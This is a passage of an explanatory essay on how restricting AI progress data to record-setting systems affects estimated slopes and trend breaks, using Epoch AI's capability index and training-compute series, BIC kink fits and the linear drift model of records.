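# Detecting trend breaks in record-setting AI systems versus all systems

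## Frontier series, records and trend breaks

A trend break is a date at which the slope or level of a trend changes. People who study progress in artificial intelligence look for breaks to learn whether the field has sped up or slowed down. They mostly use a frontier series, which includes only systems that set a record, or came close to one, when they were released. These are the systems most people care about, but new records keep arriving even when systems in general are not improving, and how fast the records rise depends partly on how many systems people try.

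### One scatter, two series

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, gives each model a single score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index combines results from many benchmarks, the standard tests of the field. Its scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The data of 1 September 2026 cover 230 systems, from Meta's LLaMA models of February 2023 to releases of mid-August 2026. The scores form a broad, rising cloud when plotted against release date.

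An analyst can draw two series from that cloud. The all-observations series includes all 230 points. The frontier series includes only records, which are systems that score higher than every system released before them. If only the best system of any one day can count, 19 of the 230 qualify, so the frontier series discards more than 90% of the points.

The running maximum, the best score reached by each date, can only stay level or rise. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, describes it as a random staircase, level for an unpredictable time and then suddenly higher. The ECI data show this pattern. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and more than fifty systems came out over the next eleven months without passing it. Claude 3 Opus then passed it by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini raised the maximum by 6.6 points.

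Besides the trend, the release rate and the spread of scores affect how fast the record rises. The release rate is the number of systems that enter the dataset per unit of time. About sixty entered the ECI data in 2024, about sixty in 2025, and nearly sixty in 2026 by mid-August. The spread, written σ, measures how widely systems of the same date scatter around the trend. Systems from September 2024 scored from 87 to 137, while those from July 2026 scored from 145 to 162, though some of that narrowing may come from which small models Epoch AI chose to include. More systems or a wider spread makes a very high score more likely, so either can raise the record even if the typical score stays the same.

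### Slopes and doubling times

The slope of a trend line is the amount it rises per unit of time, which for the ECI is points per year. Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, grows exponentially, so analysts plot it on a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth factor makes a straight line. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it doubles every 12 × log 2 / log g months. A trend of "4x a year" therefore means a doubling time of six months.

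Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put the growth of training compute at 4.4x a year since 2010 for models that meet its notability criteria. This is a doubling every 5.6 months, which Epoch AI rounds to six. A newer dashboard, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, follows frontier language models since 2020 and gives their growth rate in three equivalent forms: 5x a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year. Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in compute. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute about a thousandfold, compared with about three thousandfold at 5x.

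### Kinks, jumps and how analysts find them

A trend break can be a kink, a jump, or both on the same date. At a kink, the slope changes but the old and new lines meet. At a jump, the level changes, so the new line starts above or below the point where the old one ended.

The ECI is an example with both a jump and a change in slope. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setters among non-reasoning models and another to those among reasoning models. The first rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The second line begins on 12 September 2024, nearly 5 points above the first. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of the four, a pair of such lines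 performed best overall, with a jump and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models.

In that case the analysts knew where they wanted to split the data. Often nobody does, and the date has to come out of the data as well. The usual search tries every candidate date in turn. At each one, the analyst fits two straight lines that meet there:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

Here t is time and τ is the candidate date. The slope is b before τ and b + c after it, so c is the change in slope. For each candidate date, the analyst adds up the squared vertical distances from the points to the fitted line. The candidate with the smallest sum becomes the break date.

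Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applied this method to 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Taking the running maximum left 17 data points. The search tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the range, and chose 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after.

A search like this always returns a date, whether or not anything happened. Two joined lines also never fit worse than one, because a single line is the special case in which c is zero. So the analyst needs a way to charge for the extra freedom, and the common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a fit with normally distributed errors it equals, up to a constant,

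BIC = n·ln(RSS/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared distances and k is the number of quantities the fit had to estimate. Lower is better. A single line has k = 2; the joined pair has k = 4, since the second slope and the break date both count. With 17 points, the two extra quantities cost about 5.7 units of BIC, which the kink can repay only by cutting the squared error by more than 28%. Epoch AI reported 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the pair. Worked backwards, those scores imply a cut of roughly 40%, enough to favour the kink but hardly overwhelming.

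Other versions of the search don't require the lines to meet. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems judge research experiments, fits two separate lines, split at each release date that has at least three models on each side. It compares each pair with a single line using the Chow F-statistic, which measures how much the split improves the fit, and places the break where the statistic is highest. For its main measure, the break was on 11 December 2025, the release date of GPT-5.2. Here too, the fit included only models that were at the frontier when they were released.

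A break date also needs a margin of error, which analysts often estimate with the bootstrap. They randomly sample the original data with replacement to create a new dataset of the same size, refit the model, and repeat this many times. The variation among the refitted results gives an estimate of the original result's uncertainty, though the method can fail for maxima. Epoch AI's 90% interval for its April 2024 kink runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

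### Records without progress

Systems can set records even without any underlying progress. If every system's score is an independent random draw from one fixed distribution, and no two scores tie, the nth system sets a record with probability 1/n. Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, explain this using shuffled sticks. When n sticks of random length are shuffled and laid in a row, the longest is as likely to be last as in any other position.

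The first few cases are easy to count by hand, much as *A record-driven growth process* (Godrèche and Luck, 2008) does. The first draw is always a record, because no draw comes before it. The second is higher than the first half the time. Three draws can come in six orders, and only two of them, 1-2-3 and 2-1-3, end with a record, where 3 is the highest score. Four draws can come in 24 orders, and six of those end with the highest score.

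| Draw (n) | Possible orders | Orders with the highest last | Chance of a record | Expected records so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| 4 | 24 | 6 | 1/4 | 2.08 |

The shape of the distribution doesn't affect this, because only the order of the scores matters. The records also never stop. Their expected number after n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58 for large n. That is about 3 records after 10 draws, 5 after 100 and 7.5 after 1,000.

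Without a trend, 230 draws would produce an average of 6 records. The ECI data contain 19, far more than luck alone would likely produce, so the trendless model clearly doesn't describe AI, but it is useful as a baseline. A more realistic model adds the same random draws to a steadily rising line. *Records in stochastic processes* (Wergen, 2012) reviews this linear drift model.

The rule extends to draws that arrive in batches, a case Krug considers in *Records in a changing world*. The chance that the newest batch contains a record equals its share of all draws so far. If 60 systems come out in the first year and 60 in the second, the second year has an even chance of bringing a new record. If 120 come out in the second year, the chance rises to two in three, even though systems are no better on average.

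### Why records are not ordinary data points

An ordinary straight-line fit, along with the margins of error that statistical software reports for it, assumes that points scatter independently around the line. Records violate this assumption because each one must exceed the last, so a line through them slopes upwards even if the underlying draws have no trend. Without a trend, four independent draws come in rising order only once in 24 times, and 19 draws practically never do.

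Each record score also depends on the one before it. Once the record is 126, the next has to be higher. A lucky early score therefore excludes later systems that fall just short of it, even if their scores could have helped show the trend. Godrèche and Luck point out that, when there is no trend, whether one draw sets a record is independent of whether any other draw does, so the dependence is in the scores themselves.

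Records are also unevenly spaced, becoming rarer over time even in trendless data. A record set at the tenth draw has a 50% chance of still standing after the twentieth, and one set at the hundredth has a 50% chance of still standing after the two-hundredth. The record series therefore climbs quickly at first and then flattens, even though the process that produces the scores never changes. An analyst who treated these records as independent observations could easily mistake the flattening for a slowdown.

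Anyone who wants to date a change in AI progress therefore has to decide, before fitting a line, which systems to count and whether to keep only the records. The second decision requires some idea of how keeping only records affects slopes and apparent breaks. An analyst who keeps only records needs a test that accounts for how records arise, while one who keeps every system can fit a high quantile of the data or a curve along its upper edge. Older record series from longevity, athletics and supercomputing can help somewhat in judging how far to trust a published break.

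## Choosing which systems to count, and what the choice did to the training-compute trend

An analyst first has to decide whether the trend should measure the best system available at each date or how fast a typical serious project grows from year to year. The two can move differently, for example when one company doubles the size of the largest training run while everyone else's runs stay the same size, or when many other laboratories catch up while the leader pauses.

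### The best system or the typical effort

The EU's AI Act puts extra requirements on models trained at a scale of 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps analysts count to measure compute). Epoch AI knew of more than 30 such models by June 2025. An official should follow the largest runs to predict when the first model will pass 10²⁷ FLOP, but the whole field to estimate how many companies the rule will cover in 2028, because most of those companies will be some way behind the leader.

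The best system matters because new abilities and dangers will probably appear there first. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) suggests for this reason that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention. The record is also well defined, because each date has one largest known training run, and adding small models to a database doesn't change it. A record series is the right one for studying the best system. Its dependence on the number of attempts is not a defect here, since more attempts do produce a better best system.

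The typical system is a better guide than the record to whether something changed in how people build AI, such as cheaper chips or larger budgets. Records respond to those changes too, but they also rise when more developers join in, so a bend in the record trend is hard to interpret. One bad estimate also barely affects an average over hundreds of systems.

A "typical" AI system has no agreed definition. Epoch AI's list of notable models for 2023 includes both PeptideBERT, a protein model trained with 4.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, and GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 400 million times as much. A trend line fitted to systems that vary this much depends on the mix of projects included, which changes from year to year.

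### An early disagreement over the doubling time

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gave the best-known early estimate. It included results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate how much. That left about 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. Across these systems, training compute doubled every 3.4 months and grew more than 300,000-fold in total.

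Four years later, Sevilla and colleagues assembled 123 "milestone" systems going back to 1952. Each had to learn from data, report experiments and advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of importance, such as 1,000 citations or a notable deployment. Training compute for the 98 models from 2010 onwards doubled every 5.6 months. This is growth of 4.4x a year, compared with more than 11x a year at OpenAI's rate.

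Most of the gap between the two estimates came from the dates they covered, although OpenAI also picked systems for being large and Sevilla and colleagues mostly did not. OpenAI's series ended at a high point. In the larger dataset, training compute for the 31 milestone models from OpenAI's period doubled every 3.7 months, with an interval from 2.8 to 6.2.

The selection rule had a larger effect on the apparent trend after 2015. Sevilla and colleagues separated a group of "large-scale" models, beginning with DeepMind's AlphaGo, from the rest. Training compute doubled every 9.9 months for the 16 large-scale models and every 5.7 months for the 72 regular ones. Among record-setting models alone, they found that compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015. The same dataset therefore showed either slower growth at the top or no change, depending on whether the top meant large-scale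 models or record-setting ones. The researchers also cautioned against fitting trends to record-setting compute budgets in general.

They classed a model as large if its log compute was more than 0.76 standard deviations above the mean for systems published within two years of it. They chose this cutoff by marking outliers on the chart by eye, then finding a number that selected the same systems. They disclosed this and said they were not confident in the distinction between large models and the rest. Because the cutoff was chosen to match their visual judgment, it isn't independent evidence that large models form a separate group.

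The break around 2010 looks much more robust. Before it, compute doubled about every 21 months, and starting the new era in 2012 instead barely changes the result. OpenAI used its own selection of systems and also found a doubling time of about two years before 2012 and a far shorter one after. The early data are thin, with only 19 of the milestone models predating 2010, but the doubling time fell by almost three-quarters, a much larger change than any of the later ones in dispute.

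### Rules for entering the series

Epoch AI, which grew out of the milestone project, now keeps several overlapping series. The broadest one it uses for trends is its set of notable models, whose entry criteria have changed. In 2023 and early 2024, its *Epoch Database Guide* required a model to have at least one of a state-of-the-art result, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance or significant use. By October 2024, its *Large-Scale AI Models* also listed high training cost as a reason for inclusion.

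The June 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and defines significant use as a million monthly users. It sets the cost condition at $1 million or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can also admit a model at their discretion. But a month later, Epoch AI's main data page still gave the threshold as 1,000 citations, and the *Changelog* has no entry for the change. Anyone who reuses the series should keep a dated copy of the data and the criteria.

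Notable models are the successful, popular or expensive ones, so even the "all notable models" series is not a random sample of AI projects and only approximates typical effort. Capability indices have the same problem, because their compilers choose which smaller models to test.

Epoch AI now defines the frontier by a running top N, which includes a model if it ranked among the N largest by training compute on its release date. N varies by page. It is 10 in Epoch AI's documentation overview of June 2026 and 5 on its *Records* page of November 2026, which counts 138 such models.

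A top-10 rule keeps many more points than a record rule. If compute had no trend, the nth system would be among the ten highest so far with probability 10/n, by the same shuffling argument that gives 1/n for a record. The top-10 rule would then keep about 45 of 333 systems, compared with 6 for the record rule. The first ten systems qualify automatically, and the rule becomes more selective as the pool grows.

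The 0.76 rule compares each system with others from the same period rather than with all earlier systems. If log compute follows a bell curve, the rule keeps roughly the top 22% of systems in each period. A burst of small models lowers the mean and can let in systems that would otherwise have missed the cutoff.

Lohn (2023), in *Scaling AI*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, kept every model that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder. This rule doesn't limit the number of entries, but one extreme system can exclude later models that would otherwise have qualified. If a single run used twenty times as much compute as the old record, the next model would need at least twice the old record to be included.

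### Epoch AI's 2024 comparison

In 2024 Epoch AI applied several of these rules to the same database, which had 333 compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. For each series, it fitted a single exponential and a version with one kink, and compared them by BIC. It excluded breaks that left fewer than ten points on either side. To test how stable the preference was, it repeated the comparison on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

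| Systems counted | Growth, single line | BIC, single line | BIC, kink | Samples preferring the kink | Kink date | Growth after kink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 4.1x a year | 1351.9 | 1358.1 | 42% | Dec 2018 | 5.6x |
| Top 10 | 5.3x | 239.3 | 201.4 | 100% | Jan 2018 | 3.3x |
| Top 10 without two AlphaGo systems | 5.3x | 222.4 | 201.5 | 100% | Jan 2018 | 4.2x |
| Notable language models since June 2017 | 9.5x | 682.7 | 693.2 | 23% | Sept 2019 | 6.5x |
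| Top 10 language models since June 2017 | 10.0x | 151.2 | 136.3 | 98% | June 2020 | 5.0x |

Adding a kink worsened BIC by 6.2 for the notable models, so a single line was the better model. For the top 10, the kink improved BIC by 37.9, and it also improved BIC in every bootstrap sample. The best kink for the notable models was an acceleration in December 2018, eleven months after the slowdown in the top 10. An analyst with only one of the two series could have reported that compute growth sped up in 2018 or that it slowed down, though only the slowdown had much statistical support.

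The missing break among notable models should carry some weight, but not much. Those models scatter so widely that the fitted line's prediction error on held-out data was more than four times that for the top 10. The interval for the kink date ran from November 2013 to October 2023, nearly the whole period, and growth after February 2022 could have been anywhere from 1.5x to 11.8x a year. Epoch AI said that it could not rule out an acceleration. An ordinary chi-squared test would even have favoured the kink (p = 0.011), because it penalises extra parameters less than BIC does.

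The slowdown at the frontier is much clearer as a description of the data, but its estimated size depends on the fit and on whether the two AlphaGo systems are counted. When the fit allows a jump as well as a kink, the later growth rate is 4.4x a year for the full top 10 and 4.8x without the AlphaGo systems. Across all four versions, the rate ranges from 3.3x to 4.8x, or from doubling every seven months to doubling every five and a half. Epoch AI settled on about 4x for the recent frontier and recommended 4–5x as a summary for both notable and frontier models.

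The analysts also varied N. For every value from 5 to 20, growth stayed between 5.15x and 5.44x a year, and a line with a jump and a change of slope was preferred to a single line in every bootstrap sample. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of N = 10. Selection itself could still affect the result, because all sixteen versions keep only systems near the running maximum.

Changing the kind of rule made much more difference. On the same database, the old 0.76 rule gave growth of 3.7x a year (90% interval 3.4x to 4.0x), while the top 10 rule gave 5.3x (4.9x to 5.7x), and the intervals don't overlap. A plausible reason is that the 0.76 rule selects a similar share of each period's systems, so its trend should stay close to that of notable models in general, which was 4.1x. Epoch AI preferred the top 10 rule because it is less sensitive to outliers and low-compute models, and better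 matched what the staff thought of as frontier models. Those are sensible reasons, though the last is again a judgement made after seeing the data.

Narrower selections can change the estimate more. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models alone grew by 10.9x a year, but that estimate is based on only five models and its interval runs from 4x to 63x. For all OpenAI models that had been in the company's own top 10, the rate was 5.3x a year.

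The choice of systems would have greatly changed a forecast of training compute. Using data up to June 2020, Epoch AI found that training compute grew 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Suppose a forecaster had started from GPT-3, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP in May 2020, and projected the largest model of March 2023. The notable rate gives about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the frontier rate about 7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. The frontier rate was the relevant one for projecting the largest model, but its projection was more than three times too high because growth at the frontier had already slowed.

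Lohn had reached a similar result with the 10% rule a few months earlier. A trend line with a slowdown beat a straight one by 32 BIC units, and Lohn counted anything from 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Lohn's explanation was that each further gain in performance takes far more money. Epoch AI tentatively suggested instead that developers before 2018 had been using much less compute than they could have, and that growth slowed once they had used up the slack and needed large dedicated clusters. The slowdown is equally consistent with both explanations.

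Lohn also noted that compute for all models, not only the largest, might be growing more smoothly at a lower level. Testing that would take a dataset representative of all models, which is hard to get. Epoch AI's fit to notable models is consistent with this suggestion, but those models are hardly representative either.

### Two AlphaGo systems

Epoch AI once described AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, more than ten times larger than anything before them. Because of their size, and because most of their compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit. Including them made growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, lowering the later rate from 4.2x to 3.3x.

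The same two points shaped an earlier argument that OpenAI's trend had ended. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had less than doubled between 2018 and 2021. This comparison depended on AlphaGo Zero, because GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute by the estimates of the time.

Epoch AI's more recent table of notable models replaces those estimates without explanation. It lists 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master, less than a hundredth of the earlier figures. If the new values are right, neither system set a record. Google's translation system GNMT had already used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in September 2016, and by October 2017 AlphaGo Zero would have ranked fifth and AlphaGo Master tenth. GPT-3 would have used nearly 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

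In the record series redrawn from that table, compute rose about 14,000-fold in the four years from AlexNet to GNMT. It doubled every 3.5 months, almost the same rate OpenAI found. The record then rose by only a third until September 2019, so there is still a pause, but it starts in late 2016 instead of late 2017. Two revised estimates moved the apparent break by a year, though they would barely change a line fitted to all 428 models in the table.

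The old figures would have affected the 10% rule most. They put AlphaGo Zero above 10²³ FLOP, so a later model would have needed more than 10²² FLOP to enter the series. In the current table, no model reached that level until NVIDIA's Megatron language models in September 2019, so the series would have had a gap of almost two years in the period where analysts were looking for a break.

### Current figures

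The dashboard rate of 5x a year for frontier language models is the trend for the top 5 models. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4x to 6x and describes it as a rise of roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. The 4.4x rate for notable models is less settled than it looks, because Epoch AI's page gives 4.4x in the headline but 4.7x in the regression table, with an interval of 4.3x to 5.2x.

The gap between the frontier and the wider field therefore looks smaller than it did in 2024, but the two figures cover different periods as well as different systems. The starting date matters because a series that begins in 2020 leaves out most of the pause in the late 2010s. In a separate analysis of hardware, cluster size and training time, Epoch AI found that frontier compute had grown 4.2x a year since 2018. The estimate changed little whether the analysis used the top 5, 10 or 15 systems, or started in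 2017, 2018 or 2019.

### How an inclusion rule can move a break

Citations take years to accumulate, so a 2025 paper has had little chance to collect the 5,000 that a 2017 paper has had nine years to reach. Recent models therefore mostly have to qualify through a state-of-the-art result, a large user base or a high cost, all of which favour big training runs. Smaller influential models from the same years will join the series later, once they have enough citations. Until then, large models are overrepresented in the newest part of the series, which can make growth seem to have sped up recently.

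Delays in data collection bias the results in the same direction. Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months. An analyst can check for both problems by dropping the last year or two, or by rerunning the fit on an old copy of the database.

In compiling the milestone dataset, Sevilla and colleagues found citations and historical importance hard to judge for models from 2020 onwards, so they selected those models subjectively. A change in the trend near 2020 could therefore reflect the change in how they chose models.

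Cost thresholds bring in models that would not have qualified before. Even if Epoch AI applies the $1 million condition to every year, it will mostly affect recent ones. In 2018 OpenAI believed that the largest training runs used hardware worth single-digit millions of dollars, and each run accounted for much less than that, so hardly any model of that time could have qualified by cost. Today an expensive model can qualify without a benchmark record or many users, which raises recent values in the series.

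Once the most expensive model costs more than $100 million, 1% of its cost exceeds the fixed minimum, so the 1% condition makes the threshold rise with that model's cost. Part of the notable series is therefore chosen by closeness to a record, much as Lohn's series is.

A trend can also break when one subfield catches up with another. Suppose the largest language models start a hundredfold behind the largest models of any kind, and grow 10x a year while the overall frontier grows 4x. They gain a factor of 2.5 each year and catch up after about five years. From then on they are the frontier and can grow only as fast as budgets and hardware allow, so the language-model trend slows even though the overall frontier is growing at the same rate as before.

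Epoch AI interpreted its own language data this way. Growth among the top 10 language models slowed to about 5x a year around June 2020 (interval April 2019 to December 2021), close to the release of GPT-3. The 9.5x a year growth among all notable language models since 2017 reflects the rise of the subfield more than the growth of the largest runs. This interpretation is convincing because the rate after the break is close to that of the wider frontier, but it is less certain than it looks because Epoch AI considered the data consistent with up to 7x a year.

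Finally, developers can stop publishing training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Records* page, the database has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%. Companies have the strongest commercial reasons to keep their largest runs secret, and a frontier series depends on those runs. The gaps could therefore bias the slope, which would not happen if the missing models were a random selection.

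Epoch AI estimates some of the missing compute figures. According to its *Estimation* page, staff use hardware, training time and model size where they can. Where details are scarce, they may infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute is known. If the developer has since found a more efficient method, its model will score well with less compute, and the estimate will be too high. Epoch AI limits this error by comparing models of similar efficiency, but the estimates could still hide a real slowdown in compute. The least certain estimates, including GPT-4's, have a 90% range of about 31-fold in either direction.

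The record series can also show a false slowdown. In mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 5x growth a year, the record would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. If a company trained a model with that much compute but didn't disclose the figure, the record series would go flat in mid-2025 while actual training runs kept growing.

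## How keeping only records changes the slope

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts growth at 5.3x a year for models in the running top 10 and 4.1x for notable models in general. The largest developers may have expanded faster than everyone else. A growing number of releases could also steepen the frontier line, even if every developer expanded at the same rate, because the top values tend to be higher when there are more systems.

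### Ten releases by hand

In an invented example, one developer releases a system each year for ten years. Scores rise by 2 points a year on average, with some scatter. From the sixth year, a second developer also releases one system a year.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 5 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 16 | 12 | 19 | 20 |
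| Second developer | | | | | | 9 | 13 | 21 | 14 | 23 |
| Running maximum, first developer only | 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 20 |
| Running maximum, both | 5 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 16 | 21 | 21 | 23 |

The first developer sets six records, with scores of 5, 6, 12, 16, 19 and 20. A least-squares line has a slope of 1.82 points a year through all ten scores and 1.77 through the six records, so dropping the other four scores barely changes the slope. Both slopes happen to be slightly below the true 2 points a year.

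The second developer's systems are no better than the first's. Some lie above the true trend line and some below, and their differences from it cancel exactly. The slope across all fifteen scores is 1.95. There are still six records, but 21 and 23 have replaced 19 and 20, and the slope through the records is now 2.17. Adding the five systems raised the slope for all systems by 0.13 and the slope for records by 0.40. Someone who saw only the records would think progress had been 22% faster with the second developer than without.

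The record slope could just as easily have fallen with different random scores, so the example shows only that the effect is possible. Working out how large the effect usually is requires a model.

### The linear drift model

The mathematicians Ballerini and Resnick introduced the linear drift model in the 1980s to describe sports records in a population of improving athletes. The nth system scores

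X_n = Y_n + c·n

where c is the drift, the amount by which the trend rises from one release to the next, and the Y_n are independent random draws from one fixed distribution. The newest system has a head start of c over the one before it, 2c over the one before that, and so on. To keep it from setting a record, an old system must have been luckier by more than the head start.

Without drift, the chance that the nth system sets a record falls as 1/n. Ballerini and Resnick proved that with upward drift this chance settles at a constant above zero, as long as the scatter has a finite mean. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) outlines the reason. An old system needs extraordinary luck to beat the newest one, and the chance of such luck shrinks so quickly with age that the sum over all earlier systems stays finite, however long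 the history. In practice, a new system competes only with fairly recent ones.

The effect of drift on which systems set records depends only on its size relative to the spread. Multiplying every score by ten makes both the drift and the spread ten times larger, and the same systems set the records. Gouet, Lafuente and colleagues (2020) state this as a general property of the model in *Exact and asymptotic properties of δ-records in the linear drift model*. The drift c is therefore most useful when expressed in units of σ.

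For most kinds of scatter, nobody has an exact formula for the chance of a record. Franke and colleagues found approximations for very small and very large drift, but no general method for the range between. The best-known case with an exact formula is scatter that follows the Gumbel distribution.

### An exact solution

The Gumbel distribution describes the largest of many independent draws, for a wide class of distributions whose upper tails thin out quickly. The chance that a draw falls below y is

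F(y) = exp(−e^(−y/σ))

The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with its peak at zero and a longer tail on the right. In its formulas, σ is the scale, and the standard deviation is 1.28σ. Far into the right tail, scores become about 2.7 times rarer with each additional σ. About one draw in 20 lands more than 3σ above the peak, while about one in 500 million lands more than 3σ below it.

The main reason for using a Gumbel distribution is that it makes the algebra tractable. It fits the full range of real AI scores badly because there are many low-scoring systems. But those systems don't set records, so the shape of the upper tail matters more here. A Gumbel upper tail is at least plausible because developers often release the best of several candidates.

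It works out because of an identity:

F(y + a) = F(y)^(e^(−a/σ))

The left side is the chance that a new system with random part y beats one old system when it has a head start of a. According to the right side, this equals the chance of beating a fraction e^(−a/σ) of a present-day system. An old system therefore counts as part of a rival, and the older it is, the smaller the part. With c in units of σ, the newest system counts as 1, the one before it as e^(−c), the one before that as e^(−2c), and so on. The shuffled-sticks argument for trendless draws then carries over, and the chance that the newest system is the best equals its share of the total:

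p_n = 1 / (1 + e^(−c) + … + e^(−(n−1)c)) = (1 − e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−nc))

Franke and colleagues derive the same formula by integration. With no drift, every system counts fully and the chance of a record is again 1/n. With upward drift, the denominator approaches 1 as n grows, so the chance of a record approaches 1 − e^(−c).

Suppose the trend rises by 10 points a year, σ is 5 points and developers release 60 systems a year, figures loosely like those for the ECI. The drift per release is a sixth of a point, or 0.033σ. The tenth system then has an 11.6% chance of setting a record, slightly above the 10% it would have without a trend. The hundredth has a 3.4% chance, compared with 1% without a trend, and later ones have about a 3.3% chance, which works out to about two records a year.

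The number of records a year hardly depends on the release rate. If the trend rises by b a year and developers release λ systems a year, the drift per release is b/(λσ) in units of σ. When this drift is small, it almost equals the chance that a release sets a record. Multiplying by λ gives b/σ records a year, because doubling the number of releases halves each one's chance. In the long run these records have to add up to a rise of b a year, so the average record beats the previous one by σ.

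The ECI data don't fit this model well. The running maximum rose from 126 in March 2023 to at least 162 in July 2026, in at most 17 steps, so the average step was a little over 2 points. That would imply a σ of about 2, but the systems of July 2026 alone span 17 points. With a σ of 5, the model would give only about seven records over the same period. The strongest developers' scores are probably closer together than those of the field as a whole, and each developer probably builds on its own last system instead of drawing a new score independently. If so, σ in these formulas should be the scatter near the top, which is smaller than the scatter of all systems.

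### A constant release rate lifts the line

The same way of counting rivals gives the height of the frontier. A system released s years ago counts as e^(−bs/σ) of a present-day one. If developers have always released λ systems a year, all past systems together count as

N = λ·∫₀^∞ e^(−bs/σ) ds = λσ/b

The frontier is therefore as high as the best of N systems released today. In the example, the trend takes half a year to climb by σ, and developers release 30 systems in that time, so N is 30.

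The best of N Gumbel draws also follows a Gumbel distribution, with the same shape but shifted upwards by σ·ln N. So, on average, the frontier sits above the average system by

σ·ln(λσ/b)

With the example's numbers, the gap is 17 points. If the release rate doubles from 60 to 120 a year and stays there, the gap grows by σ·ln 2, or 3.5 points, which is about four months of progress. After that, both lines keep rising by 10 points a year. A constant release rate, however high, affects the frontier's level but not its long-run slope.

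The frontier takes time to reach its long-run slope, because the first entries in a new dataset have no earlier systems to compete with. If the dataset begins at time zero, the frontier's slope at time t is b/(1 − e^(−bt/σ)). In the example, it is 15.8 points a year after six months, 11.6 after one year and 10.2 after two. As in trendless data, the frontier line starts too steep and then flattens. An analyst can avoid most of this effect by adding earlier systems, or by starting the fit once the trend has risen by several σ.

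The level of the frontier also depends on the shape of the scatter, which makes it hard to infer the typical system's level from records. In *On distribution-free inference for record-value data with trend*, Feuerverger and Hall (1996) studied inference from records by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the trend that makes the observed records most probable. If the analyst assumes the wrong distribution, the estimated level can stay wrong no matter how much data arrives, and the estimated slope converges more slowly than it should. They proposed a method that doesn't assume a distribution.

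### A growing release rate tilts it

Now suppose that the release rate grows at a continuous rate g, so that it multiplies by e^g each year. Past systems count for less because the trend has moved on, and there were also fewer of them. The integral gives

N = λσ/(b + σg)

where λ is the current release rate. Since λ grows at rate g, so does N, and ln N rises by g every year. The frontier's lead over the average system, σ·ln N, rises by σg a year. The frontier slope is therefore

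b + σg

If b is 10, σ is 5 and releases double every year, then g is ln 2, or 0.69, and the frontier rises by 13.5 points a year while the average system improves by 10. About a quarter of the apparent progress at the frontier comes from the growing number of attempts, and this contribution continues as long as releases keep doubling. If the number of releases shrinks each year, the frontier rises more slowly than the average.

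The formula gives a rising frontier even when b is zero. Sports statisticians have known about the general effect for decades. Wergen recounts that Yang showed in 1975 that exponential growth in the number of athletes is enough to keep the record rate from falling to zero, because each new year then accounts for the same share of all attempts so far. In *Evolution of athletic records* (2007), Gembris, Taylor and Suter derived formulas for how much records improve when performance stays constant. They found true improvement in only 20–50% of the world-record disciplines they examined.

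Using a top 10 instead of strict records doesn't remove the effect. With Gumbel scatter, the tenth-best score is lower than the best, but growth in releases raises both by σg a year, so a wider cutoff lowers the trend line without changing its slope. The stability of Epoch AI's growth rate across cutoffs is therefore not evidence against selection, because release growth would steepen the trend by the same amount at each cutoff.

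### Normal and other scatter

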